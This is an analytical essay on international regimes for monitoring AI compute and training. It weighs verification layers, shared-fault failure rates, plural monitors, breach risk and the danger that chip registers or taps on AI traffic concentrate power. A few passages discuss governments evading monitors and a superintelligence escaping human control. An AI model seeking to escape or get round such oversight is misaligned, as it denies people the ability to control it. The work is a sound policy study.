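In a larger case in the United States, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), announced on 13 November 2024 that intruders linked to the Chinese government had broken into the networks of several telecoms companies. The intruders stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement, which might show a foreign government whom American investigators were watching. The agencies did not say whether the intruders had entered the interception systems. The following August, CISA (2025) and agencies from several other countries warned that Chinese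 state-sponsored hackers, whose activity overlapped with that of the group Salt Typhoon, were keeping long-term access to networks around the world.

Abelson and his 14 co-authors, who include some of the inventors of modern cryptography, were responding to American and British demands that the police always be able to read encrypted messages. The first of their three general objections was that guaranteed access would end secure systems' practice of throwing away each key after use, which stops a thief who breaks in later from reading old messages. The second was that it would make software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. When the US National Security Agency examined telephone switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted to it.

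Their third objection is the most relevant to a monitor. Access for the authorities creates "concentrated targets", because anyone who steals the authorities' keys can see everything the authorities can. A thief may learn a lot by watching only a few people. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the tapping of about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, or one Italian in 10,000. The targets included politicians, judges and business leaders, so Abelson and colleagues conclude that no major business or political deal in the country was truly private.

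A monitor that counts chips would be a much less attractive target than a system that can read everyone's messages. Its register would still show where the world's AI data centres are, which an enemy could use to choose targets in a war. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A monitor that can halt chips is far more dangerous in the wrong hands, which is another reason to keep detection separate from enforcement.

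The usual protection for very valuable keys is to keep them offline or split them among several people. Abelson and colleagues argue that this would not work for the police, who want data quickly. A monitor can partly avoid this problem because only its alarms are urgent. An alarm could reach every party within minutes, while the host's raw data could stay locked until several parties agreed to open it.

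The objection about old data is harder to answer, because re-examining old traffic with better tools would require each host to store years of customers' conversations that it might otherwise delete. The parties could limit this by keeping only a random sample. A 1% sample would expose far fewer customers and still reveal a disguise used in thousands of records.

### Six layers and one shared fault

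Redundancy is the natural defence against all these failures. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification, from security features in chips to national intelligence, are meant to be "largely independent". If they were fully independent and each missed a violation 20% of the time, all six would miss it about 0.006% of the time (0.2⁶).

This holds only if nothing can disable several layers together. Engineers call one fault that does so a common-cause failure. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a fault that blinds all six layers. The chance of missing a violation becomes:

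0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 2.0%

| Layers, each missing 20% of violations | All miss, if fully independent | All miss, with a 2% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 2.0% |

In the earlier example, with ten prohibited jobs a year, six independent layers would miss one about every 1,600 years. With a 2% chance of a shared fault, they would miss one about every five years. Reducing that chance would help much more than adding layers. Three layers with a 1% chance of a shared fault would miss 1.8% of violations, slightly fewer than six layers with a 2% chance. The 20% miss rate for each layer and the 2% chance of a shared fault are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often any of the layers would fail.

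An undeclared data centre is an example of a shared fault, because nobody can attach a network tap or a power sensor to a building they don't know about, or interview its staff. The three remaining layers would together miss the site 0.8% of the time. If its chips also came from factories that the monitor did not watch, only whistleblowers and national intelligence would be left, and they would miss it 4% of the time. That is more than 600 times the figure for six independent layers.

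Baker and colleagues make a related point about the claims a monitor has to check. It must establish that hosts describe their declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that declared sites do no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared sites. A government that wanted to cheat would target whichever claim the monitor checked least well, so the whole system is roughly as strong as that check. Spending more on taps at declared sites would achieve little if undeclared sites were the weak point.

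People outside the technical system can sometimes make up for this. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated its size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention had no inspections, so this was not a test of six layers, but it shows that one kind of evidence can succeed where another has failed, though it may arrive many years late.

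The most serious shared fault would be the operator. If all six layers report to one office, incompetence or corruption there disables all six. Turchin's worry about a blind spot at the centre of an over-centralised system applies here, because a monitor cannot independently check the people who run it, even with better sensors. In his own AI Police plan, a superpower would watch every laboratory in the world with nobody watching its own.

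### Several monitors and no global regulator

The main alternative is several monitors with separate operators, each watching everybody, including the countries that run the others. The United States might run one, China another, and a group of smaller countries a third, with no worldwide regulator overseeing them.

Nuclear arms control offers precedents. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's compliance through their own national institutions, while the IAEA carried out multilateral inspections. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s, and the IAEA inspects those sites as well.

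Independent monitors would make different mistakes, so comparing their results is useful. Suppose each of three monitors has the same error rates as the single check in the earlier example of a million jobs a year.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Prohibited jobs detected |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor working alone | 1,000 | 99% |
| Any one of three | About 3,000 | More than 99.99% |
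| At least two of three | 3 | 99.97% |
| All three | One in 1,000 years | 97% |

Requiring two of three monitors to agree works better than a single monitor on both measures. The parties could also use two rules at once, sending inspectors whenever any one monitor raised an alarm and considering penalties only when two agreed. If each alarm took two days' work, fewer than 30 inspectors could handle 3,000 alarms a year. Most of the benefit of using several monitors would disappear if they made the same mistakes.

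Three monitors give an intruder three ways in. If each has a 5% chance of a serious breach every year, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 40% with one monitor and 79% with three. If every monitor held a full copy of the hosts' secrets, using three would nearly double the risk of those secrets being stolen. Abelson and colleagues made the same objection to giving thousands of police agencies access to messages.

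Splitting each secret so that an intruder needs the shares of two monitors would help only if the operators also replaced the shares regularly. Replacing them every year would cut the ten-year risk to about 7%. If the shares never changed, an intruder could steal one in the second year and another in the ninth, and the risk would be about 35%, hardly better than with a single monitor. The operators would do best to leave the raw data with the hosts and hold as little of it as possible.

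Using more operators could leak more information to the monitors themselves, because each operator is also a potential spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this problem limited an earlier agreement. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

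Daley argues that verification problems are especially likely to make one another worse in AI, because better analysis software extracts both more secrets and more evidence of cheating from the same data. Plural monitoring is an example. If three operators each insisted on seven visits a year, a site would receive 21. Joint visits would cut this to seven, but a host that deceived the joint team would deceive all three operators. A reasonable compromise would be to share the physical inspections and the simplest sensors but keep the analysis separate. The monitors would still have some faults in common, and the 2% in the earlier calculation might be hard to reduce much further.

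Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA found no evidence that the country had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but American intelligence agencies disagreed. The IAEA was right. Its report did not prevent the invasion, but it gave governments that opposed the war an independent finding to rely on. If the United States had controlled the only monitor, those governments would have had to argue against the sole source of evidence.

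Monitors can often settle disagreements about facts by comparing readings and inspecting the site again, but this does not settle disagreements about rules. If the American monitor limited training runs to 10²³ FLOP and the Chinese monitor limited them to 10²⁴, they could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts about the same laboratory. Plural monitors therefore don't need a global regulator, but they do need a common list of violations and a procedure for changing it. The third monitor would also have to be independent of both superpowers, or one of them would control the verdicts.

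Each monitor should be able to raise an alarm without permission, but none should have the power to halt chips on its own. If each had a 1% chance per year of accidentally causing a worldwide stoppage, having three monitors would make such an accident about three times as likely.

### Preparing for a miss

Even a well-designed set of monitors would probably miss something eventually. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider this a reason to prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage from whatever goes wrong and recovering quickly. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues against non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. It calls the policy brittle because a single shock, such as the leak of a model's weights, can undo its protection. It also argues that relying on non-proliferation distracts people from defences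 closer to where the harm would happen. Resilience measures such as spare hospital capacity and secure banking software are useful no matter who built the AI used in an attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a monitor is brittle in this sense, because it gives no protection against a model that already exists, and a copied model can spread much faster than inspectors can travel. But they also expect AI to change the world gradually, over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that a superintelligence will suddenly escape human control. Advocates of a monitor fear such an escape, and spare hospital beds would not help much against it. The disagreement is largely about whether people would still be able to learn from the first serious failure. They probably would be after cyberattacks by criminals using a leaked model, but they might not be if the failure involved a superintelligence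 with its own goals.

A society can monitor AI development and build defences at the same time. Baker and colleagues think verification can't hold back a given capability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest it could be used to watch the most advanced systems, so that people can understand new capabilities and use them for defence before they spread. On that view, a monitor that works for ten years and then fails has still been valuable if people used the ten years to repair software and prepare for epidemics. If they did neither because there were no alarms, they would face the failure with ten more years of accumulated chips and no better defences.

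## Would it concentrate power?

Rival governments have good reasons to stop one another from taking over a monitor, but much less reason to stop one another from using it against their own citizens. Even a monitor with honest staff, no security breaches and no single country in control could leave ordinary people with less power over the governments that run it.

Critics fear that this loss of power could become permanent. Defenders of monitoring reply that advanced AI will concentrate power with or without monitoring, and that a supervised slowdown gives people their best chance of keeping some of it.

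### A dictatorship that never ends

Advocates of global surveillance often cite Nick Bostrom, but he was frank about its dangers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and alert an officer if someone seemed to be building a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom calculated that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

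Bostrom also warned that surveillance could help a despot stay in power or let an intolerant majority police private life, and that people who felt permanently on the record might stop saying anything unusual. A bad faction that captured a world government could forbid every experiment that might show people a better system. He considered it risky to prepare the machinery of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody plans to use it that way. He proposed requiring the consent of several independent parties and showing each official only what that official needed to know.

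The economist Bryan Caplan explained in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why a totalitarian world government might last much longer than a national one. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and their successors relaxed controls, and people in both countries could compare their lives with those in freer and richer ones. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and its people would have no other countries to compare it with. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand.

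MIRI's draft agreement would be far from a world government because countries would keep their own laws, borders and elections. Caplan's main safeguard, the existence of independent countries, would therefore survive. Plan A would weaken that safeguard more, because the US and Chinese governments would decide how capable everyone else's AI could be.

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett behind MIRI's report on halting dangerous AI) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a light monitor would have to become more intrusive. As cheaper chips and better algorithms let smaller machines do dangerous training, he argued, enforcing a permanent ban would eventually require something like a world government with power over ordinary computing. If the computation needed kept halving each year, then after a little over 13 years a single H100 could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP training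 run in 28 hours. Enforcing the ban would then require knowing about every such chip on earth.

### What each kind of monitor would reveal

What an abuser could gain depends mostly on what the monitor records.

| What the monitor covers | What an abuser would learn | What the abuser could do with it | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip locations | Who owns AI chips, and where | Choose targets for seizure or sabotage, or harass a disfavoured company | Owners of many AI chips |
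| Training runs | The size, timing and perhaps the methods of each run | Steal trade secrets, or favour a friendly developer | AI developers |
| AI traffic | What people ask AI systems, and the replies | Find opponents, read their plans and blackmail them | Nearly everyone who uses AI |
| Researchers | Who has rare skills, where they work and whom they meet | Force them to work for the government, or silence them | Perhaps tens of thousands of people at first |

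According to *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), governments use AI surveillance against citizens to collect information for targeting individuals and to control the flow of information online. A register of chips is nearly useless for either purpose. A tap on AI traffic would be very useful for targeting individuals, and if it could block messages as well as copy them, it would also let a government control what people could find out.

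AI traffic is unusually revealing because people censor themselves less with AI systems than with one another. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, compares prompts to conversations with oneself, where there is no audience. AI companies already hold records of these prompts, and the firm considers it inevitable that somebody will subpoena or sell them.

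Reading these conversations would also cost far less than Bostrom's tags. Suppose a billion people each exchange 5,000 words a day with AI systems. At six bytes a word, that is 30 terabytes a day, or about 11,000 a year, and at $20 a terabyte the disks would cost roughly $220,000. An AI model could read all of it for about 25 cents per person per year at $0.10 per million word fragments, about the price of the cheapest commercial models in 2025. A government that could see the text could therefore search it for dissent without great effort.

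Monitoring researchers affects far fewer people, but it can intrude more on their lives. MIRI's draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its limits on research. Under Plan A, governments would instead require developers to publish their research. The forum post *total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the plan. Publication has an advantage over interviews because it gives a potential abuser no information that others lack. But somebody would still have to check that laboratories weren't keeping their best ideas secret, and the obvious way to do that is to watch the researchers.

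If the operator of a chip register could also halt chips, it could silence a newspaper or an opposition party that depended on them. To do so, it would need only the customer's name and location.

Baker and colleagues built some protection into their six layers of verification. They confined the scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users would fall outside it. They also wanted to keep models, data and code confidential, and to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. The limit on scale is the most useful of these protections for ordinary people, although Barnett's argument implies that there would be pressure to lower it as smaller runs became dangerous. The confidentiality rule mainly protects hosts from foreign spies, and would do little for a citizen whose own government ordered a company to hand over her conversations.

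### The comparison with controlled drugs

The best defence of the chip rules is Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would also publish basic facts about their work and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Alexander thinks this closely resembles how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not made America a police state.

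Alexander expects modest costs. He thinks chips might become a few percent more expensive, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. The chip industry, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would become more heavily regulated than 95% of them. These are guesses, and a chip expert he consulted put the current level of regulation much lower, at the 20th percentile. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, by Plan A's estimate, and no government could organise that in secret.

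He also points out that much of this regulation already exists. Hardly anybody objected in January 2026 when the Trump administration required chipmakers to identify their customers, and their customers' customers, before certain sales.

The comparison with medicines works well for factories and warehouses, and factory inspections stayed within their purpose. It works less well for people, because American pharmacies also enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can search, and these records became useful to the police. In 2012, the Drug Enforcement Administration demanded patients' records from Oregon's database without the court order that Oregon law required. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that federal law overrode the state's protection.

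Alexander was answering people who called the chip rules a panopticon, and he is probably right about those rules. 1a3orn objects mainly to the taps on AI traffic. Under Plan A, these would give governments access to the plain text of almost everything that passes between people and AI systems. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns all come to rely on AI, as Plan A predicts, whoever reads that traffic can monitor most economic and political activity. 1a3orn compares this to giving a government physical access to every file on your computer. Both could be right, because a country could adopt the chip rules without the taps.

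### Would the privacy rules hold?

Plan A does include a privacy rule, "zero data retention", which means that a company does not store what users type or what the AI answers. 1a3orn considers the protection thin. On 1a3orn's reading, Plan A has three worldwide caps, measured in chips equivalent to an H100:

- 100,000 for consumer use with zero data retention, and only with comparatively weak AIs
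- 100 million with "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means that companies would keep only some conversations
- 100 billion with no limit on what companies keep

If the world filled all three caps, about one chip in a million would run fully private conversations, and about one in a thousand would offer at least partial privacy. At first, with 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, the first two caps would cover every chip. But Plan A would let computing power grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, so the private share of AI use would shrink in the same years that people came to depend on AI for most of their work.

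The fully private allowance would still be enough for some personal use. Shared among 8 billion people, 100,000 H100s provide about 1.25 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per person. If a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per word fragment and the chips run at a fifth of their theoretical speed, each person could have about 1,000 fragments a day, or perhaps 800 words. That would cover a few sensitive medical questions, but it would be too little to run a company or an election campaign.

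Daniel Kokotajlo replied to 1a3orn without disputing these figures. He said that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of private use, and without its ban on new open-weight models, which anybody can download and run themselves. This is a significant concession, because it means the monitor does not need most of the access that alarmed 1a3orn. A later draft could change the caps.

Enforcing the privacy rule is the harder problem. If either superpower abandoned the deal, both would lose their data centres, but Plan A has no comparable penalty for a government that quietly starts keeping its citizens' conversations. 1a3orn therefore calls the rule "completely detachable" and expects governments to drop it.

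Deletion is also very hard to verify. A year of a billion people's conversations would fit on fewer than 400 30-terabyte disks, which a government could hide in one room. Never letting the text leave the machines that process it is safer. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data stays inside the monitored facility and outsiders receive only information the parties agreed on beforehand. The hashing that Cankaya and colleagues propose would also keep messages from a foreign operator, but the host's own government could demand the originals, which the host has to keep.

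Limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips might let the monitor avoid reading people's conversations. Ordinary training requires chips to exchange updates to a model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, an update is about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take 28 hours, while text conversations need far less capacity. Inspectors could check the cables without reading the data passing through them. Developers are working on training methods that send smaller updates less often, so the limit would slow prohibited training but not reliably stop it. As one layer among several, it would still reduce how often the monitor had to look at people's conversations.

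### Would life without a monitor be more private?

Kokotajlo's main answer to 1a3orn was that surveillance would be worse without a deal. In the AI Futures Project's less cooperative scenarios, a few companies in one or two countries hold the most powerful AI, and the public cannot see how they train it. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have AI near the frontier. Alexander reports a forecast that, under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power in 2035.

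People already have less privacy than critics of the plan sometimes assume. OpenAI employees, for example, have read what users wrote and considered whether to tell the police. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, the company disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen of its staff had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company decided not to.

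Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, thinks the plan focuses on the wrong institution. In a critique quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he argues that state machinery enabled more of history's horrors than commerce did. Network taps and control over most of the world's training chips would give governments more of that machinery. The verification scheme is meant to detect countries that break the agreement, and Krier finds little in it to stop a government from abusing its new powers. He thinks moving power from laboratories to governments does not solve the problem of concentration.

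The AI Futures Project replied that governments already have most of these powers. An American president can direct companies under the 1950 Defense Production Act or use export controls to block a model's release. The taps would let foreign governments and the public see what the American government can already see, so *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes them as a way to spread power.

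That reply is convincing about training but weak about conversations. If developers publish their training code, outsiders can check whether a company has built a secret loyalty into its AI, and the company loses an advantage over everyone else. But users' conversations can't be published without destroying their privacy, so transparency would not extend access to them beyond the officials who controlled the monitoring.

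A power is also weaker when it is harder to use. A commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* noted that a president who tries to commandeer a company uses up political capital and may lose in court. In 2016, Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and the FBI eventually dropped the case after finding another way in. Another commenter, replying to 1a3orn, noted that an official who wants AI conversations without good reason now has to lie to a company, but with direct access to the hardware might not have to lie to anyone. Governments should therefore have to ask a company, and a court, for any conversation, even if their devices could collect it.

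A Plan A co-author later acknowledged, in the same discussion as the reply to Krier, that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects governments to behave badly. Scher and colleagues similarly admit that MIRI's draft agreement would open some routes to authoritarianism, though fewer than the present course. Their claim is somewhat easier to believe than Kokotajlo's, because an agreement that stops AI from becoming much more capable leaves less for a government to read. However, its research restrictions would burden scientists more.

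The defenders are right if a deal would reduce the risk of a lasting dictatorship by more than it adds, but nobody knows either amount. Suppose the present course has a 20% chance of ending in one and a deal would halve that. The deal would reduce the total risk if it added 5 percentage points of its own, and would make no difference if it added 10. A monitor confined to chips and large training runs adds little danger, so it can be worth having even if the present course is safer than Kokotajlo thinks. A monitor that reads conversations adds more, so the present course would have to be much more dangerous to justify it.

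Life without a deal may not be very private either. 1a3orn told a commenter that, in that case, the chance of people still being able to run competitive open-weight models privately throughout the transition to superintelligence was pretty low, but saw no reason to stop fighting for it. Private options protect even people who never use them, because if only criminals and dissidents used them, using one would attract suspicion.

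### The plan next door

One commenter on 1a3orn's critique argued that no plan of this kind can avoid concentrating power. In the commenter's view, any plan *X* that makes AI safe and leaves power widely shared has a neighbouring plan *X\**, identical except that the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and they will always find it rational to choose *X\**. For example, the United States and China could adopt Plan A without zero data retention. The commenter thought that only "Plan S", a shutdown of advanced AI development, could avoid this problem.

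The reply was that concentration comes in degrees. A group of governments that includes some real democracies is much better than a single dictator, and AI tends to concentrate power under any plan. That is true, but it doesn't explain why governments would choose *X*.

Rivalry protects some parts of the plan much better than others. The neighbouring plan appeals to both superpowers only if it leaves neither worse off.

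| Part of Plan A | Whom it mainly protects | Who could block its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Each superpower inspects the other's data centres | The other superpower | The other superpower |
| Either superpower can halt the chips | The other superpower | The other superpower |
| Developers publish their research | The public, smaller companies and, partly, the rival | Perhaps the rival, which would lose its view of new methods |
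| Smaller countries receive a share of computing power | Those countries | Only countries with leverage, such as makers of chip equipment |
| Companies delete users' conversations | Users | Neither superpower has an obvious reason to |

So the argument is strong for the bottom two rows and weak for the top two. Alexander concedes a related point, that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and skip the requirement to publish algorithms, which spreads power.

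But the commenter's claim that people in charge will always prefer the version that gives them more power is too strong. Every group that has drafted a constitution could have put fewer limits on itself, and some accepted limits because they needed other people's consent. Several American states ratified the Constitution in 1788 while asking for amendments, and the Bill of Rights followed in 1791. Politicians who expect to lose an election some day also have a reason to limit what the next government can read. This reason is much weaker in China, where the Communist Party does not expect to lose an election.

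The public is therefore likely to have the most influence before the governments sign. A legislature that ratified the chip register first and left the privacy rules for later would lose its best chance to secure those rules. It should insist on a single vote for both, and make the monitor's legal authority lapse if the government stops honouring the privacy rules.

How easily a government could switch to the neighbouring plan also depends on engineering. If a tap already delivers readable text to officials, they can start storing it by changing a setting. If every device can send only a count of operations, they would have to replace hardware at thousands of sites while rival inspectors watched. Technicians would talk, and journalists would have time to ask questions. By choosing the second kind of device, the parties can make a switch to *X\** slow and conspicuous, though not impossible.

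Banning secret retention of users' conversations might also give the superpowers a security reason to protect users. Stored conversations are valuable training data, so a government that secretly kept a billion people's chats would have an advantage in a covert AI project. If the agreement treated this as a violation, each side would have a reason to look for it on the other side. Inspectors would struggle to find hidden disks, as the storage figures imply, but defectors and spies might do better.

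Another commenter hoped that competition would help, because European governments will want to process state secrets on European AI without being spied on by one another, and so may build auditing that ordinary customers could also use. 1a3orn doubted that Europe would offer this protection to foreigners, or that any of the large powers values privacy enough to compete on it.

Plan S could also concentrate power if governments shut down AI development everywhere else but kept one secret laboratory for themselves. They would have the world's best information about whether anybody was catching up. A shutdown has the large advantage of removing the taps on AI traffic that worry 1a3orn most, but it still needs a monitor and somebody to watch the people who run it.

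### How long would it last?

The risk of abuse grows with time, and the designs differ greatly in how long they would last. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. MIRI's agreement has no fixed end and would last until people could build superintelligence safely.

Advocates of a ban do not want it to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it cannot, because researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to create AI or some rogue group would get around the ban. It says that holding humanity at its present level forever would probably take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". It instead proposes using biotechnology to make future researchers much more intelligent, so that they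 could solve the problem that today's researchers cannot. That would probably take decades.

The table shows why the difference between one decade and three matters. It assumes a 1% chance that the monitor comes under abusive control in its first year.

| Assumption | Chance of being in abusive hands after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk each year, with a 20% chance each year of recovering | 4.3% | 4.8% |
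| 1% risk each year, and no recovery | 9.6% | 26% |
| Risk doubles every ten years, and no recovery | 9.6% | 51% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. If people can recover from abuse, the danger levels off and a long agreement is not much worse than a short one. If they cannot, as Caplan fears, each extra year adds to the total danger. The bottom row represents Barnett's argument that the monitor becomes more intrusive and therefore more tempting to abuse.

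Plan A contains a small example of this tightening. According to Alexander, if production of consumer devices seemed likely to roughly double from its present level, governments might have to limit it through tradable permits, or require makers to redesign phones and laptops so they could not train AI. Without an AI-driven economic explosion, this would happen around the mid-2030s. A permit system for laptops is mild compared with a freedom tag, but rules that began with a few factories would by then affect nearly every household.

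Ending the monitor could also become more dangerous over time, because Forethought expects a sudden race if Plan A breaks down, and that race would be faster the more chips had accumulated. Officials who wanted to keep the monitor forever would then have a sincere argument that ending it was too dangerous. A government could renew it every few years, with proper votes, and never find a safe time to stop. Limiting the growth in chips would also reduce this pressure to renew.

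Somebody also has to decide when the monitor is no longer needed. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council would be a natural judge of whether superintelligence had become safe to build, but its members would lose their authority if they decided it had. They would also know that approving it too early could be fatal, while refusing for too long would deprive other people of the benefits of AI without harming the Council. The parties could give the question to a separate scientific body whose members have no role in running the monitor, and require the Council to respond publicly to its findings. They could also fix some of the tests in advance, before anyone's career depends on the result.
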